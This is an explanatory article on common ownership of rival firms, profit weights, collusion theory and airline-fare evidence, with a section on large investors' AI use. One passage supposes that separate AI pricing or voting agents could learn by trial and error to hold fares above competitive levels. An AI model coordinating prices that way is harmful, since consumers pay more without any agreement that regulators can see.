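# AI agents that manage stakes in competing firms, and the risk of tacit coordination

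## Investors that own competing firms, and the AI systems they use

Common ownership occurs when the same investor holds shares in two or more competing firms. It is a normal result of diversification. For example, an investor who wants a stake in air travel without betting on a single company might buy some shares in every airline. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that this could weaken competition, because an airline whose main shareholders also own its rivals has less reason to take passengers from them. They still disagree about whether this happens in practice. Large investors have begun to hand parts of their research, voting and, in a few cases, portfolio decisions to AI systems.

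Suppose a fund owns 6 percent of each of four airlines that fly the same routes. At each airline's annual meeting, shareholders elect directors and vote on the chief executive's pay. An AI system collects the companies' filings, summarises them and drafts a recommendation on how to vote on each item. An employee looks over the drafts, and the fund votes. One owner, using one AI system, has then had a say in who runs all four rivals and what their managers earn bonuses for, even if nobody involved thought about ticket prices. In 2024, several Republican-led US states sued large institutional investors over similar shareholdings in coal producers.

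A fund like this usually belongs to an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money and usually votes the shares it holds for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the best-known examples. Many of their funds are index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 for large US companies, and so own rivals automatically. Asset managers rarely send anyone to a shareholder meeting. Instead, they cast a proxy vote, instructing someone else to vote for them. They also talk privately with a company's management, which the industry calls engagement. Voting and engagement make up most of stewardship, the term for what a shareholder does to influence a company. Proxy advisers are firms that advise investors on how to vote.

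An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by trading, voting or setting a price. Much of the software that investors use today, such as a program that summarises a filing when an analyst asks, is not an agent by this definition. This distinction affects how much of the risk already exists.

### How a fare can rise without an agreement

Two airlines, A and B, fly the same route. Each charges $200, carries 100 passengers a day and spends $100 per passenger, so each earns $10,000 a day. If only A raises its fare to $220, it loses 20 passengers a day, of whom 15 switch to B and 5 stay home. A then earns $120 on each of its remaining 80 passengers, or $9,600 a day. This is $400 less than before, so an airline that cares only about its own profit keeps its fare at $200.

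But B has picked up 15 passengers worth $100 each, a gain of $1,500. The two airlines together are $1,100 better off, so an investor with equal stakes in both would welcome the change. If A's managers take that investor's interests into account and value each dollar of B's profit at more than about 27 cents of A's own, raising the fare is worthwhile. This is a unilateral effect: competition softens because A's own incentives have changed, and A would raise its fare even if B didn't react. The profit weight (κ) is the value a firm places on a dollar of its rival's profit, as a fraction of a dollar of its own. At 0 the firm ignores its rival's profit, and at 1 it behaves as if the two had merged.

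The airlines can keep fares at $220 even without a shared investor. At that fare, each carries 95 passengers and earns $11,400. If one airline goes back to $200 while the other stays at $220, it earns $11,500, which is $100 more. But if the other matches the cut the next morning, both are back to earning $10,000. An airline that expects this response keeps its fare at $220, and so does its rival. Keeping prices high in this way, by responding to one another over time without an agreement, is called tacit coordination. The $220 fare is supracompetitive, meaning that it is higher than independent rivals would charge in a single round of competition.

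In the familiar case of explicit collusion, the two pricing managers agree by phone to charge $220. A's passengers pay the same fare in all of these situations, so no one can tell from the fare alone which situation produced it.

Much of the worry about common ownership concerns the unilateral effect. Ederer and Tecu (2025) emphasise in *Common Ownership* that shared shareholders can raise this concern simply by bringing the firms' incentives into line, without explicit coordination or collusion. Researchers have proposed that this alignment could occur through direct talks with investors, shareholder votes, executive pay and directors who sit on more than one board.

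### How much common ownership there is

The most cited measurement, summarised by Ederer and Tecu, comes from the economists Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson. They used the holdings that institutional investors report to the US securities regulator to compute the profit weight that the theory implies for every pair of S&P 500 firms in every quarter from 1980 to 2017. This weight is how much a company would value a dollar of another company's profit if it ran itself for its shareholders' whole portfolios. The average rose from just over 20 cents in 1980 to almost 70 cents in 2017. In the airline example, the fare rise starts to pay at 27 cents.

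The 0.7 is calculated from who owns what and an assumption about how managers respond to their owners. Nobody observed a firm acting on it. Critics doubt the assumption because managers may not have the same incentives or information as their shareholders. The average also includes pairs of firms that don't compete, such as an airline and a drug maker, so it measures the potential for harm across the economy but gives little information about any one market.

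Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz added data for 2003 to 2020 on company insiders and other large holders who do not file as institutions, whom the original data left out. According to Ederer and Tecu, they found that between 10 and 20 percent of firms had a dominant activist, insider or non-financial holder among their largest shareholders. Insiders reduce common ownership because they tend to hold undiversified portfolios, while activists increase it because they quite often own several firms in one industry. The same study found that common ownership is generally higher within industries than across them, so the average over all pairs of firms probably does not exaggerate the overlap among competitors. Other researchers have documented rising common ownership across 49 countries and a good deal of common ownership among start-ups owned by venture capital funds, although the data on start-ups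 are much poorer.

### What AI does for large investors now

The clearest case of AI use in shareholder voting is JPMorgan, whose asset-management business decided around the start of 2026 to stop using proxy advisers for US companies and rely on an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* describes a company memo in which JPMorgan presented this as a first for a major investment firm. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. It takes over work that investors had mostly bought from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, which together hold more than 90 percent of the market for proxy advice.

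Accounts differ on how much the system does. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm memorandum that relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that Proxy IQ manages votes and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which AI helps staff assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research. Since 1 April 2026 the firm has used no outside proxy research on US companies, except for votes that it must delegate, for instance because of a conflict of interest.

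People still make the formal decisions. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), committees of senior investment, legal, compliance and risk staff approve the voting rules each year. Some rules fix the vote in advance, but others leave it open on matters such as executive pay, mergers and contested board elections. In those cases, an employee called a proxy administrator judges whether the firm's past practice settles the question or the portfolio managers have to decide. The administrator can refer hard cases to the committee. Staff may also override a fixed rule if they record their reasons. Portfolio teams may vote against each other, and in 2025 they did so on 2,198 of the 100,672 proposals the firm voted on, or about 2 percent.

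So the software shapes what people see before they decide. On a routine item under a fixed rule, this could amount to most of the decision, because the outcome may depend on how the system interpreted the filing. The software matters less for index funds, which own rivals by design, because J.P. Morgan Asset Management may leave the vote to an outside voting service when only certain index-tracking portfolios hold a stock.

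JPMorgan's departure has not visibly weakened the proxy advisers. *Staying Alive* (2026), by the consulting firm Teneo, compares votes at S&P 500 meetings in the first half of 2026, after both JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had left, with those of a year earlier. In many categories, the gap in support between proposals ISS favoured and those it opposed had grown. This does not quite prove influence, since ISS and investors may dislike the same proposals for the same reasons, but there is no sign in these results of a general move away from shared advice. US regulators are pushing for such a move. On 3 December 2026, Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called on investment advisers to depend less on any single source of voting advice. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), guidance the agency had updated the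 day before says that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser. They may also decline to vote, copy the proportions in which other shareholders voted, or let their clients choose.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest at $2.1 trillion, uses AI more widely but has delegated less to it. About half of its roughly 700 employees build their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to an April 2026 Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The tools monitor the 7,000 companies in the portfolio for financial, environmental and governance risks, and help staff prepare for meetings with them. In a May speech to the Norwegian parliament, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, the fund's chief executive, Tangen (2026), said it can now monitor every company in its portfolio at any time, in most of the world's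 languages. He also said that trading costs fell by 30 percent, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025, and that AI was a significant part of the cause.

People still make the investment decisions at the fund in Oslo. Trading comes closest to an exception, because AI analyses when to trade and when to wait. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expects agents to eventually make some limited decisions while staff monitor them, but as of April the fund had not taken that step because the tools still made errors. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, does not work with other investors on votes or investment decisions. It has, however, spent three years working with other asset managers to build support for simpler, longer-term share awards for US chief executives. The campaign is lawful and fairly ordinary, and it shows how one investor's view on pay can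 reach many companies at once.

The research firm Morningstar found that fewer than 20 asset managers, all with established quantitative systems, were using generative AI, the kind that produces text and code. The technology sped up their work but did not make decisions, according to Investment Week's *AI adoption concentrated and acting as ‘accelerator’ not ‘decision-maker’ in asset management* (2026). The consultancy Mercer found wider use of AI in a survey of 131 managers, reported in Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* (November 2026). In that survey, 55 percent had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, another 27 percent were running pilots, and 91 percent planned to use more AI within a year. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mercer counted AI of any kind, required its use in only one strategy per firm, and relied on managers'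 own reports. Only 8 percent of the managers credited AI with better returns or steadier portfolios, while 69 percent reported efficiency gains.

*BlackRock, Vanguard, Fidelity lead inaugural AI index for asset managers* (Randall, 2026) summarises an AI index of 30 large investment managers that the benchmarking company Evident published on 17 November 2026. Evident counted 320 publicly disclosed uses of AI, and nine firms accounted for 45 percent of them. BlackRock ranked first, partly because of Asimov, a research platform whose agents analyse earnings calls and research notes to support its funds, and Vanguard ranked second. According to Ederer and Tecu, both are among the three managers whose holdings add more to common ownership than plain index-tracking would explain. The most advanced users of AI and the largest common owners therefore overlap to some extent.

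Hedge funds bring AI closest to the investment decision. Bridgewater runs a $4.5 billion fund in which machine learning generates, tests and evaluates investment ideas, and Man Group has agents that formulate and test trading hypotheses. Because macro funds like Bridgewater's mostly bet on interest rates, currencies and whole markets, that fund is unlikely to hold long-term stakes in several competing firms, such as airlines.

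It is also unclear how well such systems would do with more freedom. JPMorgan researchers compared AI agents with the historical record of a standard portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, and the agents did better every time. But Shaw (2026) reported in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. Any test on past markets has this problem when a language model's training data may include what happened next.

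### Three routes to harm

AI could make a common owner's influence cheaper and more exact. Stewardship teams have always had little time for each company. J.P. Morgan Asset Management ended 2025 with 31 stewardship specialists for 10,182 shareholder meetings, or about 330 each, although portfolio managers and analysts share the work. An investor with so little time per company can hardly work out which pay plan at which airline would discourage a fare war, even if it wanted to. An AI system that follows every company continuously could do that analysis for very little money. The harm would be a unilateral effect that works through the profit weight, which is the weight a firm gives to its rivals' profits, and it depends on investors having both a motive and a way to influence management.

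AI agents could also learn to coordinate without a common owner. If two airlines use separate pricing agents, each designed to maximize its earnings over many days, the agents may learn by trial and error to charge $220 because undercutting repeatedly reduces their earnings. Agents that trade or vote on behalf of rival investors might also learn to coordinate. The harm in these cases would be tacit coordination, and whether it occurs depends on how learning systems behave when they interact repeatedly.

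A third possibility is that competing firms or investors rely on the same algorithm provider, a company whose software or model makes decisions for several clients. Their choices could then move together even if the clients don't respond to each other or share an owner. Proxy advice had this structure long before AI, with two firms supplying recommendations to most of the market. Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to follow JPMorgan and develop their own models. Whether this reduces their reliance on a shared source depends on what those models run on. If most in-house tools add little to the same two or three language models, investors who left a common adviser may again have a common supplier, and the shared supplier would be harder to notice because each client's tool has a different name.

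## How stakes in rivals change what a firm wants

In the airline example, A's managers gain by raising the fare once their profit weight κ exceeds about 0.27. The value of κ depends on the shareholdings, which are mostly public, and on an assumption about which owners the managers listen to. Nearly all of the disagreement is about that assumption.

Standard economics assumes that each firm maximises its own profit. *Common Ownership in America* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) traces the usual justification to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that investors discipline firms that fail to act at least roughly like profit maximisers. But this justification depends on what investors want, and an investor who owns two rival firms does not want either of them to maximise only its own profit.

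### From shareholdings to a profit weight

Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *The Competitive Stock Market as Cartel Maker*, imagined two investors who each own one of two competing firms. By buying shares in each other's firms, the investors could reduce competition and collect monopoly profits. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, reached the same result with investors who diversify only because they dislike risk. The modern notation comes from O'Brien and Salop (2000), whose *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* separates two rights that a share normally combines, a claim on the firm's profits and a say in its decisions. The paper studies firms that own parts of each other, but the same algebra applies when an outside fund owns parts of both.

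Write β_fs for the fraction of firm f that shareholder s owns, and π_f for the profit of firm f. The shareholder's whole portfolio then earns

v_s = Σ_g β_gs π_g

where the sum runs over every firm g, including f itself. Shareholders with different portfolios will disagree about what firm f should do. Rotemberg's solution was to suppose that managers strike a compromise: they give each shareholder a control weight γ_fs and maximise the weighted total, Σ_s γ_fs v_s.

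The rest is bookkeeping. Substitute the first expression into the second and collect terms. The firm's own profit appears multiplied by Σ_s γ_fs β_fs, and the profit of a rival g appears multiplied by Σ_s γ_fs β_gs. Dividing everything by the multiplier on the firm's own profit doesn't change which decision is best, and it leaves the firm maximising its own profit plus κ_fg times the profit of each rival g, where

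κ_fg = Σ_s γ_fs β_gs / Σ_s γ_fs β_fs

The top of the fraction measures how much of the rival belongs to the shareholders whom f's managers heed, and the bottom measures how much of f belongs to them. The weight is above zero if any shareholder with influence at f owns part of g. The textbook case of κ = 0 holds only if managers ignore every shareholder who also owns part of a rival, which is a fairly odd assumption about a company whose largest shareholders are index funds.

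Almost any theory of how companies are run fits this formula if one picks the control weights to suit, as Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) point out in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*. The formula therefore predicts very little until one chooses γ. Most studies assume what economists call proportional control, setting γ equal to β, so that an owner of 5 percent of the shares gets a control weight of 5 percent.

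Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of A and 20 percent of B. Each firm also has a founder who owns 20 percent of it and none of the other. Small investors own the remaining 60 percent of each firm, and none of them owns shares in both. Under proportional control, only the fund adds to the top of the fraction, and it adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The fund and A's founder each add 0.04 to the bottom. The small investors add almost nothing there because the formula squares their tiny holdings. A million people who split 60 percent of A equally add 0.00000036 in total. So κ ≈ 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, and A's managers value a dollar of B's profit at about 50 cents.

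If both founders sell half their shares to small investors, each founder's term in the denominator falls to 0.01, and κ rises to 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If the founders sell all their shares, κ comes very close to 1 and the two firms should behave as if they had merged, even though the fund still owns only a fifth of each.

### Who has a say

Many economists are suspicious of the control assumption because it makes κ jump to 1. The owners of the other 80 percent of A want it to compete hard against B, but their wishes don't affect the calculation because each of them holds only a small stake. κ would be about 0.99 even if the fund held only 1 percent of each firm and a million small investors shared the rest equally.

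Some of this is reasonable, since someone with forty shares rarely votes and never gets a meeting with the chief executive. But in *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition*, Vravosinos observes that the weighted-average model produces the effect mechanically and to an extreme degree under almost any choice of control weights. Vravosinos instead proposes treating a firm's conduct as the outcome of bargaining among its shareholders, who may have unequal power.

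The formula also looks wrong at the other extreme. Suppose A's founder owns 51 percent of its shares. Proportional control still implies that A's managers value B's profit at about 13 cents on the dollar because of a fund that the founder can always outvote. Backus and colleagues assume proportional control themselves, but caution that they know of no formal model of shareholder voting that leads to it. O'Brien, who had helped build the framework nearly two decades earlier, put "the unsettled state of knowledge about how ownership translates into control" first among the problems he discussed in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019).

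κ depends heavily on the control weights. In the case without founders, where the fund holds 20 percent and small investors hold the rest, κ would be 0.2 instead of nearly 1 if managers gave every shareholder the same control weight, whatever the size of the holding. Equal weights also have an absurd consequence: an investor with a huge stake in B could sharply change A's aims by buying one share of A. Market data can't easily show which weights are right. A large company has thousands of shareholders and an industry has only a handful of firms, so even a researcher who knew every κ could not work out the control weights from them.

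Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, estimated the harm from common ownership under several theories of control, using a model of all listed US companies. They assumed that owners' interests affect what firms do. With control in proportion to shares, common ownership in the model destroyed 13.2 percent of total surplus, the combined gains of consumers and firms, in 2021. Letting only shareholders with at least 5 percent of a company influence it reduced the loss to 9.2 percent, and allowing for managers who are hard to dislodge reduced it to about 3.5 percent. Giving large owners influence beyond their share of the stock made almost no difference. The estimates vary roughly fourfold, but even the lowest would be a serious loss if owners' interests do affect what firms do.

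Two firms can put different weights on each other's profit. Suppose A's founder keeps 20 percent while B's founder drops to 10. A then puts a weight of 0.5 on B's profit, but B puts 0.8 on A's, because B's founder has a smaller stake to offset the fund's. Backus and colleagues show that κ under proportional control is always the product of two factors. The first is the similarity between the two firms' lists of shareholders, which is the same in both directions. The second depends on shareholder concentration, measured as the sum of squared holdings. It is the square root of the ratio of the rival's concentration to the firm's own. In the example, the similarity is 0.63. Multiplying it by 0.79 gives A's weight on B, and dividing it by 0.79 gives B's weight on A. Among S&P 500 firms, the concentration factor accounts for about a third to a half of the variation in κ, so a high κ is not simply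 a sign of overlapping owners.

*Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium industry, describes a case in which two competing refineries give unequal weight to each other's profits. Two partners each own half of one refinery, and one of them also owns all of the other. The jointly owned refinery then gives its competitor's profit full weight, while the competitor gives the joint refinery's profit a weight of only one half.

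The weight a firm puts on a rival's profit can exceed 1. Suppose the only large investors in A and B each hold 1 percent of A and 2 percent of B. Under proportional control, A's managers value a dollar of B's profit at two dollars of their own, and would give B money if they could. Economists call such transfers tunnelling, and had thought that a company without a controlling shareholder could not have an incentive to make them. Taken literally, the theory implies that more than a tenth of S&P 500 firms were tunnelling by 2017. Backus and colleagues considered this implication unrealistically strong, and took it as a sign that economists understand too little about how companies are governed.

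### What it does to prices

If κ is right, its effect on prices still depends on how the firms compete. The simplest case to solve is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the market then sets the price. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output.

When A makes one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit but pushes the price down on everything else it sells. An independent firm stops there. A firm with a positive κ also counts the lower price on B's output, at κ times its full value. With a and b for the two outputs, A's best choice satisfies

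90 − 2a − b − κb = 0

B faces the same condition with the letters swapped, so each firm makes 90/(3 + κ).

| Profit weight κ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | MHHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 900.0 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 991.8 | 7,500 |
| 0.8 | 23.7 | 52.6 | 1,009.7 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 1,012.5 | 10,000 |

At κ = 0.5, the price is more than halfway from the competitive level to the merged one, and the firms earn over 80 percent of the extra profit that a full merger would bring. Consumers lose about 478, while the two firms together gain about 184. Nobody receives the difference, because some buyers who would pay more than the cost of a unit no longer buy one.

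A's shareholders would not agree on how much it should make. Suppose B makes 25.7 units. A's founder would then want A to make 32.1, while the fund, which owns as much of B as of A, would want it to make 19.3. The 25.7 units that A actually makes are halfway between. Fox and Patel, in *Common Ownership: Do Managers Really Compete Less?* (2022), object to this step in particular. They argue that the theory has managers serving a "blended shareholder" who doesn't exist. In a typical large US company, the three biggest asset managers together hold about 21 percent. If the owners of the other 79 percent have no stake in rivals, they want more output from the company than the common owners do. They would benefit if the whole industry held back, but they would benefit more if their own firm produced more while its rivals held back.

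The fund may also be worse off if there is a competitor it doesn't own. Suppose there is a third firm, C, with the same costs and a founder who owns all of it. If all three firms act independently, each makes 22.5 units and earns 506, and the price is 32.5. If κ between A and B is 0.5, they cut back to 18 units each, while C expands to 27 and earns 729. The price rises by only 4.5, about half as much as in the market with two firms, and A and B earn 486 each, less than the 506 they earned when independent. In a calibrated simulation, Backus and colleagues also found that a competitor with no overlapping owners weakens the price effect considerably. The loss to A and B is partly specific to Cournot competition, where an outsider responds to a rival's cutback by producing more. Firms that compete by setting prices often respond to a rival's price increase by raising their own prices.

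The last column of the table gives the MHHI, the standard index of market concentration adjusted for shared owners. The unadjusted index, the HHI, is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, in percent, so two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. The adjustment adds, for each firm and each of its rivals, κ times the product of their market shares. At κ = 0.5, this adds 0.5 × 50 × 50 = 1,250 for each firm, or 2,500 in total. A shared owner with a fifth of each firm therefore raises the index from 5,000 to 7,500, halfway to a monopoly's 10,000, without changing the number of firms or their market shares.

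Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop devised the index in 1986 to study joint ventures. In the Cournot model, the average markup, as a fraction of the price, exactly equals the MHHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 percent. At a price of 48.6 the elasticity is 0.944, so an MHHI of 7,500 gives a markup of 0.75/0.944, or 79 percent of the price. This matches the actual margin, which is 38.6 of the 48.6.

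The MHHI can mislead outside that model. Backus and colleagues stress that it is an outcome of competition, because it contains market shares, and so is not a measure of ownership. Calculating it also requires deciding which firms belong to the market. If firms set prices for products that differ, the index need not be related to prices, and a researcher may find a statistical relation between them even when common ownership has no effect.

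Airlines set fares, so a different calculation suits them better. When A raises its fare, 15 of the 20 passengers it loses go to B. Economists call this fraction, 0.75, the diversion ratio. B earns $100 on each passenger who switches. With κ at 0.5, A's managers treat each passenger A takes on as costing 0.5 × 0.75 × $100 = $37.50 on top of the $100 A spends on carrying that passenger, so they set a higher fare. The calculation doesn't require market shares, but it does require a good estimate of where passengers go, which is often hard to get.

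### When the same firms meet every day

The effects described so far are unilateral and arise in a single round of competition. Firms that face the same rivals for years may also coordinate tacitly, but the theory is less clear on whether a common owner makes that easier.

If the two firms in the Cournot market coordinate perfectly, each makes 22.5 units and earns 1,012.5, so their combined output and profit match those of a merged firm. Suppose each keeps to 22.5 as long as the other does, and if either ever cheats, both return permanently to the output they would choose in a single round. Whether this arrangement holds depends on the firms' patience, which economists express as a discount factor, the value today of one dollar that arrives next round. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

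If the firms are independent and A cheats, its best output is 33.75 units, which earns it 1,139.1, or 126.6 more than keeping to the arrangement. In every later round it earns 900 instead of 1,012.5, a loss of 112.5. With a discount factor of δ, the present value of these losses is 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the one-off gain when δ is above about 0.53.

With κ = 0.5, cheating is less tempting. A's best output when it cheats is now 28.1 units, which raises its own profit by 94.9 and lowers B's by 126.6. A's managers count half of B's loss, so they see a net gain of only 31.6. But the punishment is also milder. Competition between these firms is already soft, so each loses only 20.7 a round when they return to it, or 31.0 by A's count, which includes half of B's loss. The temptation and the punishment have both shrunk by about three quarters, so the discount factor needed to prevent cheating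 has fallen only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51.

So the shared owner makes coordination very slightly easier to sustain but greatly reduces the gain from it. Independent firms raise their profits by 12.5 percent if they coordinate. Firms with κ = 0.5 gain only about 2 percent, because taking their owner's interests into account already earns them most of the extra profit. If coordinating reduced each firm's profit by 50 a round, for example through the effort of watching its rival, it would still be worthwhile for the independent firms but not for the firms with the shared owner.

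Ederer and Tecu call the overall effect on collusion ambiguous for these same reasons, and the sign does depend on the model. Suppose the firms in the example instead set prices for their identical product, so that all buyers go to whichever is cheaper. In a single round, the firms undercut each other until the price equals the cost of 10 at any κ below 1, so shared ownership has no unilateral effect. But it halves the gain from cheating while leaving the punishment as harsh as before, which lowers the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price from 0.5 to 0.25. The entire danger from a common owner here comes from coordination, whereas in the Cournot case nearly all of it comes from the unilateral effect.

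Real markets fall somewhere between these cases, so there is no general answer to whether common ownership and tacit coordination reinforce or partly substitute for each other. When owners' stakes overlap heavily, substitution looks more likely where competition has already softened a lot, because coordination can add little profit. The calculation also assumes that managers can reason through the entire future of the game. Experiments are needed to test whether learning agents behave this way, with or without a share in each other's rewards.

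The discount factors leave out another possibility. If managers don't act on their owners' portfolios of their own accord, the unilateral effect never materialises. A common owner might then act as what Ederer and Tecu, drawing on the legal scholars Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld, call a cartel coordinator, helping the firms overcome the usual obstacles to collusion. Coordination could then achieve more than if the theory's main assumption held, and the 12.5 percent gain would again be available.

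### The managers in between

Every κ calculated above rests on the assumption that managers add up their shareholders' interests and act on the total. Managers also have interests of their own, which the formula can include by giving the manager a control weight. In the example where the founders have sold out, κ is close to 1. Suppose A's chief executive cares only about A's profit, perhaps because of a bonus tied to it. If this interest counts for as much in A's decisions as the fund's stake does, it has the same effect as the founder's stake did, and κ returns to 0.5. A shareholder register doesn't show whether the executive's interest counts for that much or for ten times as much.

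Fox and Patel think that managers' own preferences are generally closer to those of shareholders without stakes in rivals, who want higher output. They conclude that current levels of common ownership are unlikely to change managers' incentives enough to matter. This is a good argument against a literal reading of proportional control, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that κ is above zero, because some managers would rather have a quiet life than a price war, and a diversified owner can leave them alone.

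The theory also simplifies the fund's motives. It treats the fund's 20 percent share of the profits as the fund's own money, but that share belongs to the people whose money it invests. An asset manager earns fees, so it gains from higher profits at A and B only to the extent that they increase the assets it charges fees on. That gain may be too small to justify the cost of studying two firms' pricing closely.

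Even an owner that knows it wants softer competition still has to bring it about. Shareholders elect directors, approve mergers and a few other large transactions, and vote on proposals that the board is mostly free to ignore, but they do not vote on output. A fund that would like A to make 25.7 units instead of 30 has to use its votes and private talks to influence A, and someone inside A then has to turn the fund's wishes into a production plan.

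## What the evidence on common ownership shows

Most of the dispute concerns US airlines, because data on fares and passenger numbers are public and economists can treat each route as a separate market. An airline may have the same large shareholders as its rivals on one route but not on another. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017), the first study of whether shared shareholders raise prices, used these differences. It was published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018 and prompted much of the later research.

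### Fares on routes with shared owners

Azar and colleagues divided the MHHI for each route and quarter from 2001 to 2014 into the ordinary HHI and the part that shared owners add, called the MHHI delta. In late 2014 the delta averaged about 2,000 points. Under the guidelines of the time, US authorities presumed that a merger in a highly concentrated market would increase market power if it raised the HHI by more than 200 points.

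They then followed each airline's fares on the same route over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between routes, such as an airline's strength at its home airport. Fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership, or $6 to $14 on a $200 ticket. For comparison, the industry's net profit margin in 2015 was 4 percent. Passenger numbers were about 4 percent lower than they would have been under separate ownership. This counts against the idea that investors had bought into airlines whose routes were about to become popular, since popularity would have raised both fares and passenger numbers.

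Investors might still choose airline shares for other reasons related to fares, so Azar and colleagues looked for a change in ownership that had nothing to do with airlines. In June 2009, BlackRock bid $13.5 billion for Barclays Global Investors, an asset manager that its parent bank was selling after the financial crisis. Airline shares made up a small part of either portfolio, but the deal changed the ownership of some airlines much more than others. Barclays was the fifth-largest shareholder of AirTran and BlackRock the seventeenth, and together they would have ranked second. At American Airlines, Barclays held a large stake but BlackRock did not, so combining their holdings changed nothing.

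Azar and colleagues used shareholdings from before the deal to calculate how much it would raise the MHHI on each route, then compared fares on the most affected third of routes with fares on the least affected third. The gap showed no trend before the announcement and widened afterwards. They estimate that the deal itself raised fares by about half a percent.

The study also scales up its estimate of the deal's effect to get a much larger figure, 10 to 12 percent, for the effect of all common ownership. The deal added 91 points to the MHHI on the average route, while common ownership as a whole added about 2,000, so this figure assumes that the effect stays proportional over a range more than 20 times as wide. The years after the deal also included a recovery from recession, three airline mergers and American's bankruptcy, which make the deal's effect harder to isolate. The study controls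 for how exposed each route was to these events, but its estimates for single years are still unsteady. All five are positive, but only two are statistically significant.

In a further test, Azar and colleagues found that common ownership was still associated with higher fares when they assumed that only an airline's largest or second-largest shareholder had control. The association disappeared when they assumed that only shareholders outside the top ten had control. This result is harder to explain away, because the choice of shareholders shouldn't matter if the association is merely a by-product of how the index works.

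### The trouble with market shares

The MHHI is calculated from market shares, which depend on prices. Suppose A and B each carry 40 percent of the passengers on a route and put a weight of 0.5 on each other's profit. C, which shares no owners with them, carries 20 percent. The MHHI delta is 2 × 0.5 × 40 × 40 = 1,600. C then buys planes that are cheaper to run, cuts its fares and takes half of B's passengers. The delta falls to 2 × 0.5 × 40 × 20 = 800, and average fares fall too. Ownership hasn't changed, but a regression using the delta would link lower common ownership to lower fares. Controlling for the ordinary HHI, as the airline study does, wouldn't help in this case because the HHI is 3,600 both before and after.

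The bias can also go the other way. If B cuts its fares and wins those passengers back from C, the delta doubles while fares fall, so common ownership appears to make flying cheaper. According to *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023), economists have known for over 40 years that regressions of this kind cannot show what causes what.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested whether the market shares or the shareholdings in the delta were responsible for the result. They calculated the delta twice, each time keeping one component real and replacing the other with placebo values. It was still associated with higher fares when only the market shares were real, but not when only the shareholdings were. Dennis and colleagues therefore reproduced the original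 correlation but concluded that it is probably spurious.

Dennis and colleagues had two other objections. First, the original study measures a shareholder's control by the voting rights it reports to the US securities regulator, and investment firms report these inconsistently. With other measures of control, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Second, at least one major airline was operating in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied. Shareholders of a bankrupt company may have little say in it, and the correlation became much weaker once Dennis and colleagues allowed for this.

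Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, who wrote the original study, replied in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022). They found a flaw in the version of the test with real shareholdings, which Dennis and colleagues had designed to hold market shares fixed. If two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves, the test sets the departed airline's share to zero but keeps the other's at 50 percent, so the shares add up to only half the market. The measure therefore changes whenever the number of airlines does. Azar and colleagues rebuilt it using only pairs of airlines that were both present in consecutive quarters. The new version has almost no correlation with market shares, but it is associated with higher fares and produces larger estimates than the original study.

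The reply is convincing about the flaw. Azar and colleagues accept that market shares biased their original regressions, although they find that the bias made the effect look too small. They also accept that the effect shrinks if shareholders of bankrupt airlines have no rights, but object that Dennis and colleagues then treat a bankrupt airline as if nobody controlled it. They say these regressions don't establish cause, because investors may have chosen their shares for reasons related to fares. Dennis and colleagues have since published a response, according to Gerardi and colleagues.

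### Estimates that do without the index

Newer studies mostly don't use the MHHI. A researcher estimates how many passengers an airline loses when its fare rises, then calculates the fares airlines would have charged at different values of κ, the weight an airline puts on a rival's profit. The estimate of κ is the value that best fits the actual fares. This method, called a conduct test, avoids the problem with market shares but depends on a good model of demand and costs. Outsiders can't see what an extra passenger costs an airline, so the researcher has to infer both the cost and κ from much the same data.

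These studies don't agree either. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017) found that the original airline result did not hold in a model of this type. Park and Seo (2019) also used one and, as Ederer and Tecu report, found results consistent with the original. (Tecu is one of the authors of the original study.)

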